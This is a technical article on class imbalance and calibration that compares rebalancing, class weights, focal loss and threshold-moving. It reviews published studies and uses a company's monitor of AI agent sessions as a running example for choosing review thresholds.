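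Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes and applied it to test sets with different base rates. When one class made up 10% of the test set, correcting with the true base rates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When the test set was balanced like the training data, there was nothing to correct, and accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

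Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence on calibration in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. They worked out which probability a model estimates after random undersampling or oversampling, and proposed a plug-in correction to recover the probability in the original population. They tested logistic regression and tree-based models on two kinds of simulated data and on records from a large stroke trial. Without the correction, calibration was very poor in every setting. The corrected models were generally much closer to the observed risks and discriminated just as well, so random resampling had worsened the probabilities without improving the ranking.

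### Converting the monitor's scores

With k = 999, the company can convert any raw score by turning it into odds, dividing the odds by 999, and turning the result back into a probability.

| Raw score | Raw odds | Odds after dividing by 999 | Risk of failure | Expected loss without a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | $10 |
| 0.834 | 5.02 | 0.005 | 0.5% | $50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.9% | $89 |
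| 0.99 | 99 | 0.099 | 9% | $902 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1 | 50% | $5,000 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 10 | 91% | $9,092 |

A raw score of 0.5 corresponds to the base rate, so it means the monitor detected nothing unusual overall. The escalation threshold of 0.5% corresponds to a raw score of about 0.83. The company will send the same sessions to reviewers whether it corrects every score and uses a threshold of 0.5%, or leaves the scores uncorrected and uses 0.83.

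If the company adopted the four responses described earlier, with thresholds at 1%, 6.25% and 50%, the raw cut-offs would be 0.910, 0.985 and 0.999. These are close together because balancing spreads out low risks and squeezes high ones. Risks between 0 and 0.1% take up half of the raw scale, while risks of 50% and 91% are less than 0.001 apart on it.

Rounding can therefore destroy a lot of information. If the monitor logs scores to two decimal places, a score of 0.99 could mean any risk from 6% to 17%, and a score of 1.00 could mean any risk from 17% upwards. Storing the log-odds is safer, and the correction is then a single subtraction. If a language model outputs its suspicion score as a whole number out of 100, the score is already rounded, and no formula can recover the lost information.

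### Elkan's theorem

The correction changes a score to suit a threshold. It is also possible to change the training data so that the right threshold lands on a convenient number. Elkan proved how to do this. Suppose that a learning algorithm classifies cases with a fixed cut-off of p₀, but the costs call for a cut-off of p*. The developer should multiply the number of non-failures in the training set by

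[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

The proof uses odds. Multiplying the number of non-failures by m divides the odds of failure by m. A case with a real risk of p* should get a score of p₀, so m must equal the odds of p* divided by the odds of p₀.

For the company, p* is 0.5% and the usual default for p₀ is 0.5, so m is 1/199. The company would keep all 1,000 failures and about 5,020 of the 999,000 non-failures, making failures 16.6% of the training set. A session with a real risk of 0.5% would then score 0.5, so the default cut-off would send reviewers the sessions with a real risk of at least 0.5%.

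In this sense, rebalancing moves the decision threshold. Training on equal numbers of failures and non-failures and using a cut-off of 0.5 sets the real threshold at the base rate of 0.1%, whatever a missed failure costs. That threshold would be best if a missed failure cost $50,000. The company's failures cost $10,000, so reviewing sessions with risks between 0.1% and 0.5% would cost more than it saves.

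Balancing the classes and using a cut-off of 0.5 is the right choice for one goal, maximising the average of recall and specificity. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, proved that either balancing the loss or choosing a suitable threshold for a good probability estimate achieves the best possible average, given enough data and some mild conditions. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) describes the usual version of the second method, which is to train on the original class proportions and set the threshold at the base rate. But the average of recall and specificity does not account for the cost of a review or a missed failure.

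Experiments also support the idea that these methods have much the same effect. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared sampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost table on one dataset. When recall was plotted against the false-alarm rate, all three methods produced classifiers at different points on the same curve, and none produced a better curve.

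A threshold built into training is hard to change later. If the cost of a missed failure rose to $20,000, the company's threshold would fall to 0.25%. With calibrated probabilities, it would only have to change the threshold, but if it relied on Elkan's theorem and the default cut-off, it would have to draw a new training set and retrain. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of training with only some of the positive cases labelled, notes that Elkan's method is suitable for classifying at one chosen threshold, but not for estimating probabilities.

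Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. His theorems concern true probabilities, but a company has only a model's estimates. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* points out that moving the threshold on estimated probabilities is a common heuristic that isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

### Counting the costs twice

Costs can be included in either the training weights or the threshold, and it is easy to count them twice by including them in both. Suppose one engineer gives failures a weight of 199 because missing a failure is 199 times as bad as reviewing a harmless session. Another engineer, who knows the costs but not the weights, sets the threshold at 0.5%. A session that scores 0.5% on this monitor has a real risk of only 0.0025%, or 25 in a million, so the company spends $50 on a review that prevents about 25 cents of expected losses.

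The correct cut-off depends on everything that happened in training:

| Training | Factor k on the odds | Correct cut-off for the raw score | Real risk at which reviews begin if the cut-off is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, no weights | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Original data, failures weighted by 199 | 199 | 0.5 | 0.0025% |
| Balanced data, no weights | 999 | 0.834 | 0.0005% |
| Balanced data, failures weighted by 199 | 198,801 | 0.999 | 0.0000025% |

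Autor and colleagues' theorem gives the same answer for the second row. Once the weights include the misclassification costs, the best decision is to choose the class with the highest output, which for two classes means a cut-off of 0.5.

The mistake is hard to spot because the same weight can be chosen for different reasons. Autor and colleagues used a ratio of 99 to 1 in their experiments and noted that either the cost of missing a disease or the rarity of the disease could justify it. A company that finds "weight = 99" in an old configuration file may not know which reason applied, but it doesn't need to. The weight multiplied the odds by 99 either way, so the safest procedure is to divide the odds by every resampling or weighting factor, check that the result is calibrated, and apply the costs once, in the threshold.

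The company can just as easily leave the costs out. If it divides the predicted odds by the weight of 199 but keeps the cut-off of 0.5 used with the weighted predictions, it will review only sessions that are more likely than not to fail.

### When the correction is exact

The derivations above assume that the sampling depends only on whether a case is a failure, and that the raw scores are correct for the rebalanced data.

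The sampling condition means that the non-failures in training are a fair sample of all non-failures, and likewise for the failures. King and Zeng give an example that violates it, in which a researcher compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of people in the United States who do not have the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients have sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests, so a model trained on these data would partly learn to recognise people who go to the doctor. A monitor could have the same problem if its failures came from staged attacks and its non-failures from ordinary customers. It might learn the style of the staged sessions, and changing the base rate would not fix that.

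The other condition is harder to meet, partly because rebalancing changes which inputs are most common in the training data. *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests* (2025) gives a formula for the size of this effect. When the company balances its data, sessions with almost no risk become half as common in the training set as in the original data, those with a 0.9% risk become five times as common, and those with a 50% risk become about 250 times as common.

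A flexible model with plenty of data can be accurate for all inputs. A simpler model fits best where the training data are concentrated. If the true relationship is curved and the model is a straight line, the lines fitted to the original and the balanced data will differ in slope as well as height, so subtracting 6.91 from the log-odds will not turn one into the other.

King and Zeng describe an alternative for this situation that uses weights in the opposite direction. Each class's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. On the company's balanced data, the weights would be 0.002 for failures and 1.998 for non-failures. These bring k back to 1, so the scores need no correction. Weighting can give better estimates than changing the intercept when the model has the wrong form and the sample is large, but changing the intercept makes slightly better use of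 the data when the model is right.

### Synthetic failures and hard negatives

SMOTE violates the sampling condition. It places synthetic failures on lines between real ones, so the failures in training no longer have the same distribution as real failures. It adds failures between known ones even where real sessions are harmless, and adds none just beyond the outermost failures, so the odds rise by different factors in different regions. Dividing the predicted odds by the overall ratio of failures to non-failures is therefore only an approximation, and the next section describes an experiment in which it fails.

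Hard negatives are non-failures that look like failures. Developers often keep more of these than of other non-failures because a model learns little from thousands of obviously harmless sessions. This selection depends on the inputs, so a single value of b no longer applies.

Suppose that an older monitor raised false alarms on 1% of harmless sessions. The developers keep all of those and one in 999 of the other non-failures. Now take two kinds of session that both have a real failure risk of 0.9%, one that the older monitor flagged and one that it did not. In the new training data, the unflagged kind fails 90% of the time, while the flagged kind still fails 0.9% of the time because the developers discarded none of its non-failures. Dividing the odds by 999 gives the correct risk for the unflagged kind, but for the flagged kind it gives about nine in a million, which is 1,000 times too low.

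The correction still works if the developers recorded the chance of keeping each session. They can multiply the odds of each raw score by the b that applied to sessions of that kind. Wang and colleagues (2021) study sampling designs of this type in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*. If someone picked the hard negatives by eye, or replaced them several times during training, the developers usually can't reconstruct the chance of keeping each session and have to recalibrate on labelled data.

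### Regularisation and tree pruning

Regularisation adds a penalty for complicated or extreme models to the training loss, and its effect depends on how much data there is to outweigh it. If the company undersamples from a million sessions to 2,000, the same penalty matters far more and pulls the predictions closer together. With class weights or duplicated failures, the loss grows instead, so the penalty matters less and the model can become too extreme. Neither effect shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount.

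In their study of logistic regression, van den Goorbergh and colleagues saw signs that rebalancing does more than shift predictions. A pure shift would have changed only the calibration intercept, but every rebalancing method they tried also worsened the slope. Correcting the intercept would therefore have removed most of the overestimation, but not all of the miscalibration. The calibration problems were greatest when events were rarest.

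Decision trees have a similar problem when they are pruned. Elkan shows that the proportion of failures has little effect on how a tree grows, and none with one particular rule for choosing the splits. But it strongly affects pruning, which removes branches that do not seem to help. When failures are rare, a standard algorithm often prunes the whole tree to a single node that predicts non-failure for every case. Rebalancing then produces a different tree instead of just multiplying the original tree's odds. Elkan preferred to prune little or not at all and to smooth the probability estimates in each leaf.

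### Class weights in neural networks

In large neural networks, a class weight can end up having almost no effect on the predicted odds. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers with a wide range of class weights and tracked how often each one predicted the favoured class. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but this faded with further training, and networks trained with very different class weights ended up making similar predictions. Some common techniques, including a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect.

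A large network can eventually memorise its training set and classify every case in it correctly. It can then reduce the loss on every case towards zero, and a loss that small stays small even when multiplied by 999. The derivation for class weights assumed instead that similar inputs sometimes fail and sometimes don't, so the loss is lowest at a probability between 0 and 1 that depends on the weight.

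If the weights have lost most of their effect by the end of training, correcting for them in full makes the predicted odds too low. Suppose the company trained a network with a weight of 999, but the final odds were only ten times too high. Dividing by 999 would make them about 100 times too low. A session with a real risk of 5% would get a predicted risk of 0.05%, and nobody would review it.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues later traced the fading influence of the weights to the shape of the usual log loss, which falls exponentially as a network becomes more confident. With losses that fall more slowly, the weights kept their influence even after the network had fitted all of the training data. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) analyses another remedy, which leaves more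 room between the decision boundary and the rare class. In the paper's mathematical model, this shifts the boundary without changing its direction, which has the same effect as moving the threshold.

Autor and colleagues tested whether class weights help a network. They trained deep networks on chest X-rays and on standard image datasets, either with a 99-to-1 weight on one class or with no weights. For the unweighted networks, they multiplied the predicted odds of that class by 99 after training. They judged both by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the networks trained to minimise it. The unweighted networks had a lower loss on average in all seven comparisons, by 1% to 27%. For pneumonia, which made up 0.3% of the training data, the loss was 7% lower. The gains in classification decisions were smaller, and in two comparisons there were none.

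Their explanation is that a heavy weight reduces the benefit of learning to distinguish patients by risk. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 92% for a patient with a 10% risk and 99% for one with a 50% risk, so telling them apart barely changes the loss. The results show that multiplying the odds after training can work better than weighting the classes during training. They come from two types of network and mostly from one extreme ratio, so they do not prove that weights always hurt.

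### Focal loss

Some developers deal with rare failures by changing the loss function. The best-known example is focal loss, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced for finding objects in images (*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, 2017). It multiplies the log loss on each case by (1 − u)^γ, where u is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and γ is often 2. If the monitor gives a harmless session a 1% risk, u is 0.99 and, with γ = 2, the loss shrinks by a factor of 10,000. Training then concentrates on cases where the model assigned the correct answer a low probability.

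Focal loss also distorts probabilities, but not by a constant factor. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhaisal and colleagues (2021), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, showed that the prediction that minimises it is generally not the true probability, and derived a formula to recover the true one. For two classes and a raw score s, the real odds of failure are

h(1 − s) / h(s), where h(v) = (1 − v)^γ / v − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) ln v.

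Focal loss pulls low and high scores towards the middle. With γ = 2 and no other rebalancing, a session with a real risk of 0.5% gets a score of about 12%, which multiplies its odds by 28. A session with a real risk of 99.7% gets a score of 90%, which divides its odds by about 42. No single value of k can undo both changes, but the cases stay correctly ranked by risk.

Many implementations combine focal loss with class weights. In that case, to recover the real risk, the company would have to apply the focal formula first and then divide the resulting odds by k. As with class weights alone, this works only if the network has fitted the training distribution and not just memorised the cases.

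### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment makes the same shift as balancing, but inside the training loss. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* for datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. A logit is the number a network produces for a class before converting it to a probability. During training, the method adds the logarithm of each class's base rate to its logit and computes the log loss on the result. The method omits this term at prediction time.

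Because the monitor has only two classes, the added terms lower the log-odds of failure by 6.91. If z is the log-odds that the network produces, training fits z − 6.91 to the original data, so z ends up 6.91 higher than the real log-odds. A session with a real risk of 0.9% gets a z of about 2.2, or a score of 0.90. A monitor trained on balanced data would give the same score, so the conversion table above applies without changes.

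Menon and colleagues wanted to reduce the average error rate across classes, counting a rare class as much as a common one, and dropping the term after training is correct for that purpose. A company that wants risk estimates should keep the term, so that the network predicts the log-odds in the original data. The term then has no effect on the best possible answer, but it can give training a better starting point because the network begins near the base rate instead of at 50%.

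The same shift can also be applied after training, by adding 6.91 to the log-odds of a monitor trained on the original data to produce balanced scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) shows that this is the prior-shift correction in reverse. The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, whichever of the two is larger. A team can therefore use the same model to get balanced scores for one purpose and real risks for another.

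## Deciding whether to rebalance the training data

Rebalancing the training data is useful only if it improves the model's ranking of cases or reduces the labels or computing time needed. Being able to correct the distorted probabilities afterwards is not a reason to rebalance. Higher recall at a cut-off of 0.5 is not a reason either, because lowering the cut-off on a model trained without rebalancing also raises recall.

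In most comparisons that measured ranking and calibration separately, rebalancing barely changed the ranking and made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. Training on the original data is therefore the sensible default. The exceptions mostly involve weak learning algorithms, datasets too large to train on in full, and labels that are expensive to collect.

### Rebalancing compared with moving the threshold

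Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared logistic regression models trained with and without rebalancing, using ovarian tumour data from 3,369 women, of whom 658 had a malignancy. They trained the models on data from 2,695 of the women, either unchanged or rebalanced by undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE, and tested them on the other 674. The average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every version.

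The calibration intercept was 0.05 or 0.06 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The odds formula accounts for nearly all of this difference. The training set had 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones, a base rate of 19.2%, so balancing multiplied the odds of malignancy by 4.2. The expected intercept is therefore −ln(4.2), or −1.44. After balancing, a woman with a real risk of 20% would get a score of about 51%.

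For models trained without rebalancing, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to the base rate of 0.192 gave much the same recall and specificity as rebalancing. But the rebalanced models were much worse for decisions based on predicted risk. If doctors treated patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better.

The same team simulated 24 scenarios, with base rates of 1%, 10% or 30%, between 3 and 24 input variables, and 2,500 or 5,000 training cases. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times. Without rebalancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With rebalancing, they were −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The formula gives −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85 for these base rates. The median AUROC of the models trained without rebalancing was never lower than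 that of the rebalanced ones.

Undersampling did the most harm when failures were few. At a base rate of 1%, it cut a training set of 2,500 cases to about 25 failures and 25 non-failures. With 24 input variables, ordinary logistic regression often had no stable solution on so little data, and recalibration could not fix this.

At the same base rate, the untreated models had a median recall of zero at the 0.5 cut-off. Results like this persuade people to rebalance. For example, *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* trained models on a diabetes registry with and without oversampling. The models trained without oversampling labelled almost every patient as a non-case, so they were judged useless and dropped. But their AUROC was similar to that of the models trained with random oversampling, so a lower cut-off would probably have been enough.

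### Algorithms other than logistic regression

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to six algorithms. They combined each algorithm with five treatments of the data: no correction, undersampling, random oversampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by a step that removes cases whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class. They tested the 30 combinations in 18 scenarios, with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, and generated 2,000 datasets per scenario.

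Rebalanced models consistently overestimated risk when events were a minority, apart from random forests trained with random oversampling, which were often well calibrated. The effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. These are median results for four of them at a base rate of 2%, with eight input variables and about 36 events in the training data:

| Algorithm | AUROC: untreated | AUROC: undersampling | AUROC: SMOTE | Slope: untreated | Slope: undersampling | Slope: SMOTE |
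|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Undersampling greatly improved the support vector machine's ranking and calibration slope. But its AUROC rose only to 0.84, which logistic regression had reached without any rebalancing. A team with these data could have switched to logistic regression and obtained the same AUROC without having to correct the probabilities afterwards.

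Carriero and colleagues also found that recalibration did not always repair the damage. They adjusted only the intercept, which adds the same constant to every case's log-odds and leaves the calibration slope unchanged, so an XGBoost model with a slope of 0.22 still had that slope afterwards. A method that also fits the slope could have corrected much of this, so the result is not evidence against recalibration in general. However, recalibration cannot be expected to restore the ranking performance that XGBoost lost, because it does not normally reorder cases.

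The researchers repeated the comparison on 34,098 intensive care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days. All the models trained on rebalanced data overestimated the risk of death, this time including random forests with random oversampling. Rebalancing slightly improved how well the support vector machine ranked patients by risk, but worsened the rankings from the other algorithms. A random forest trained without rebalancing ranked patients best.

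### Results on clinical data

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They retrained published and new models on balanced data and kept the rest of each training procedure the same. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, typically worsened, rising by 0.029 to 0.080.

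Their results also show when the odds formula works. This table compares the intercept it gives with the ones they measured:

| Outcome and model | Base rate | Formula | Untreated | Undersampling | Random oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
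| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula is close for undersampling in all four rows, and for logistic regression with every method. But it can be far too strong for boosted trees trained on duplicated or synthetic failures, probably because such trees isolate the small regions around the added failures, so the scores of most other cases hardly rise. If a hospital subtracted the full 3.03 from the log-odds of the SMOTE model in the last row, most of its predicted risks would be far too low. A monitoring company that used SMOTE with boosted trees and then divided the odds by 999 could make the same mistake, and its reviewers would miss failures.

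Some models trained on the original data were poorly calibrated. A random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care had a calibration slope of 0.11. A model for cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30, about what balancing the classes would produce at its base rate of roughly 3%. That model may already have been trained with class weights, which would make it a poor control.

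In *Impact of random oversampling and random undersampling*, Yang, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2022) studied rarer outcomes. They predicted 21 outcomes for people taking medication for depression, using three American insurance databases and one German health-records database. The data had between 8.6 and 245 non-events per event, with a median of 84, so the lowest base rate was about 0.4%. They reduced this ratio to 20, 10, 2 or 1 and trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models.

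On average, neither kind of resampling improved the AUROC, either on a model's own database or on the others. For logistic regression and XGBoost, the AUROC on the original database always changed by less than 0.06. Random forests sometimes lost more after oversampling. Models overestimated risk more as the training data became more balanced. Correcting the models to the original ratios made their calibration similar to that of models trained without resampling, although random forests with oversampling then slightly underestimated risk, the same kind of overcorrection as in the boosted trees above. A later version of the study covered 1,566 models and reached the same conclusions, according to Intharah and colleagues.

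### Recalibrating after SMOTE

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared repairs for random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups cases into ten bands by predicted probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each band, weighted by the number of cases in the band.

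| Treatment | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

(Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two recalibration methods, which fit a smooth curve and a step function respectively.)

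These averages are weak evidence about rare failures, even though SMOTE and class weights look almost harmless in them. Four of the five datasets had base rates between 24% and 35%, where balancing multiplies the odds by only two or three.

Liu also tested the prior-shift formula on gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE. The formula raised the average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu attributes the formula's poor result to the way SMOTE changes what failures look like, as described earlier. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show how much of the problem came from SMOTE. Gradient boosting already had a calibration error of 0.082 without it, so even a perfect correction for SMOTE would have left most of the error in place.

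Liu's conclusion that undersampling hurt calibration mainly by shrinking the training set is weaker than it looks. On the dataset with the rarest failures, 34 among 2,417 cases, undersampling left about 50 training cases and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the small training set because a random forest trained on another balanced sample of the same size had an error of 0.397. But because both samples were balanced, both models had a shifted base rate as well as little data, so comparing them cannot separate the two causes.

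The shifted base rate alone could explain the calibration error. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict 0.5 for every case, and at a base rate of 1.4% its calibration error would be 0.486. Applying the prior-shift formula to the undersampled model would test this better, because any remaining error would come mostly from the small sample.

Liu also calls the AUROC loss from recalibration negligible, at 0.002. That figure compares the recalibrated SMOTE model (0.848) with the untreated one (0.850). The SMOTE model had an AUROC of 0.867 before recalibration, so it lost 0.019, more than SMOTE had gained. Platt scaling does not reorder cases, so the loss must come from another part of the procedure, perhaps from setting aside 30% of the training data for recalibration. In a separate run, an untreated model trained on the remaining 70% had an AUROC of 0.830, while SMOTE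 followed by Platt scaling had 0.802.

Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models, so the table also lacks a comparison a team would need. Recalibration might have made those models as well calibrated as the SMOTE models, with less work.

### Why so many papers report gains

Many papers on rebalancing measure success in ways that reward a lower cut-off. In their November 2026 review of SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies and found that none measured calibration. The most common measure, used in 41 studies, was the G-mean, the square root of recall times specificity. When failures are rare, either rebalancing or a lower cut-off can raise the G-mean a lot. Only three studies compared their method with moving the cut-off.

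The reviewers ran their own benchmark of six algorithms on 106 datasets. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the 636 combinations by G-mean, but in only 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure that is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms among the highest-scored cases. SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 combinations. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE.

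Some independent evidence favours SMOTE. The review describes a benchmark by Kovács with 104 datasets and four algorithms, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. The benchmark did not include strong ensembles such as gradient boosting. Elor and Averbuch-Elor, also cited in the review, found that balancing helped weak algorithms but not strong ones, which would explain the different results.

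Studies also differ on whether oversampling harms calibration. Intharah and colleagues found 14 medical studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine reported worse calibration after oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results.

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues report some of the largest gains in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)* (2023). They predicted unplanned readmissions for 7,570 urology patients, about 10% of whom returned within 30 days. Oversampling with ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE, raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.82 to 0.96 and that of a neural network from 0.74 to 0.93. Undersampling, which adds no synthetic cases, raised them to only 0.83 and 0.78.

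The evaluation may have caused much of this gain. Welvaars and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set, and they appear to have run it on data they had already resampled. After undersampling, the precision of logistic regression rose from 0.53 to 0.70, while its AUROC stayed at 0.77. A model with that AUROC might catch 70% of readmissions and raise false alarms on 30% of the other patients. Its precision would be 0.70 if half the test patients were readmitted, but only 0.21 at the real rate of 10%.

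Testing on oversampled data can also inflate the AUROC. A synthetic failure in the test set may lie between two real failures in the training set, so it closely resembles data the model was trained on. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applications of resampling in full and found that 46 made this error by resampling the whole dataset before splitting it. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect results became much worse when the data were split before resampling.

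Welvaars and colleagues reported that their resampled models overestimated risk. They argue that such models can still be useful when doctors only need to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. That is reasonable if resampling improves the ranking, which must be tested on data with the natural outcome rate.

### When undersampling can improve the ranking

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked out when undersampling makes it easier to rank two cases with slightly different risks. It changes the gap between their predicted probabilities, and training on less data makes the predictions noisier. The ranking improves if the gap grows by a larger factor than the noise:

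b / [p + b(1 − p)]² > σₛ / σ.

Here p is the risk, b is the share of non-failures kept, and σ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the predictions before and after undersampling. If the company balances its data, b is 1/999, and the left side is about 250 at a risk of 0.1% and 28 at 0.5%. Above a risk of about 3%, it is less than 1, so the gap shrinks.

Undersampling stretches the gap by a factor of 250, but it stretches the noise as well. If a model simply counts the failures in each group of similar sessions, the gap becomes smaller relative to the noise at every level of risk, because undersampling discards information and adds none. Any improvement has to come from the way a particular algorithm learns. For example, undersampling may help if the algorithm's pruning or regularisation would otherwise remove small differences in risk.

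Andersen and colleagues found one apparent improvement in ranking across ten datasets. Undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the highest-ranked cases may have included more false alarms.

Another argument for rebalancing is that models estimate risk poorly for the failures. Wallace and Dahabreh made this case in *Improving class probability estimates for imbalanced data* (2014), where undersampling improved the Brier score calculated on the minority class alone. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reject this evidence because a model can improve that score just by raising all its predictions.

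Suppose 1,000 sessions each have a true failure risk of 0.9%, and nine of them fail. Scoring every session at 0.90 gives a squared error of 0.01 on each failure, while the correct score of 0.009 gives 0.98. On each of the other 991 sessions, the inflated score gives a squared error of 0.81, and the correct score gives less than 0.0001. The inflated score therefore has the lower error on failures, but a much higher error across all sessions.

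The concern behind rebalancing is still reasonable, because a model trained on few failures can score high-risk cases too low, as the support vector machine trained without rebalancing did in Carriero and colleagues' simulations. A team should check for this by comparing predicted and observed risks among the highest-scored cases, not by grouping cases by outcome, since the outcome is unknown when the model makes its prediction.

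### Saving computing time

Undersampling makes training cheaper, and a team can get most of the saving without balancing the classes. Suppose that the company wants to estimate how much a yes/no feature, such as whether an agent used a web browser, raises the odds of failure. If the feature is about equally common among failures and non-failures, the variance of the estimated log-odds ratio is proportional to

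1 / (number of failures) + 1 / (number of non-failures).

With 1,000 failures, the cost of discarding non-failures is:

| Non-failures kept | Training sessions | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 20,000 | 21,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 41% |

Keeping 20 non-failures for each failure removes 98% of the training data and loses very little precision. Cutting further, to equal numbers of each, saves little more computing time and loses much more information. A complex model may need more than 20 non-failures per failure because it has to learn many kinds of harmless session. The company can check this by doubling the number kept and seeing whether the ranking improves on test data.

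### Collecting a sample with more failures

Undersampling discards labels that a team already has, whereas labeling more of the likely failures adds information that the team could not otherwise afford.

Suppose the company has no labels and pays $50 for each one. A budget of $500,000 buys 10,000 labels, and a random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about 10 failures. If the company can also obtain 1,000 confirmed failures from past incidents, the formula above gives a standard error about nine times smaller. For failures this rare, an enriched sample is often the only practical way to train a model.

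In *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2003), Weiss and Provost trained decision trees on 26 datasets, varying the class proportions while keeping the number of training cases fixed. The natural proportions generally worked well for accuracy, and balanced proportions worked well for AUROC. This supports collecting more failures when each label costs money. The results don't justify discarding non-failures that are already labelled, because that would shrink the training set, and the experiment only compared training sets of the same size.

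An enriched sample still distorts the predicted probabilities, and the odds formula corrects them only if the sample meets the condition described earlier. Past incidents may not meet it because they are often unusually severe or easy to notice. A model trained on them may miss milder or less obvious failures.

### A decision procedure

1. **Train on all the original data first.** Use a strong algorithm without class weights, and choose its settings by log loss or another proper measure instead of accuracy. Set the cut-off from costs or review capacity.

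2. **If recall is too low, lower the cut-off before changing the data.** If the ranking is good but the model flags almost nothing, the cut-off is the problem. If no cut-off gives an acceptable balance of catches and false alarms, the model needs better inputs, a better algorithm or more failures to learn from.

3. **If there are too few failures, collect more of them.** Record each session's chance of selection.

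4. **If training is too expensive, discard non-failures at random.** Start with about 20 for each failure and record the share kept.

5. **If the ranking is still poor, test rebalancing as one option among several.** Split the data first and resample only the training part. Recalibrate the untreated and rebalanced models in the same way, then compare them on the same test cases at the natural rate. Use the net benefit at the chosen threshold, or the number of failures caught within the review quota.

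6. **Keep the rebalanced model only if the gain is larger than the noise.** With 200 failures in the test data, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.015, which is larger than many of the differences in these studies. Comparing both models on the same cases reduces the noise, and repeating the training with different random samples shows how much remains.

7. **Choose a correction that suits the method.** The odds formula is a good starting point after random undersampling, or after any resampling with logistic regression. Tree ensembles trained on duplicated or synthetic failures need recalibration on labelled data, as do neural networks trained with heavy class weights.

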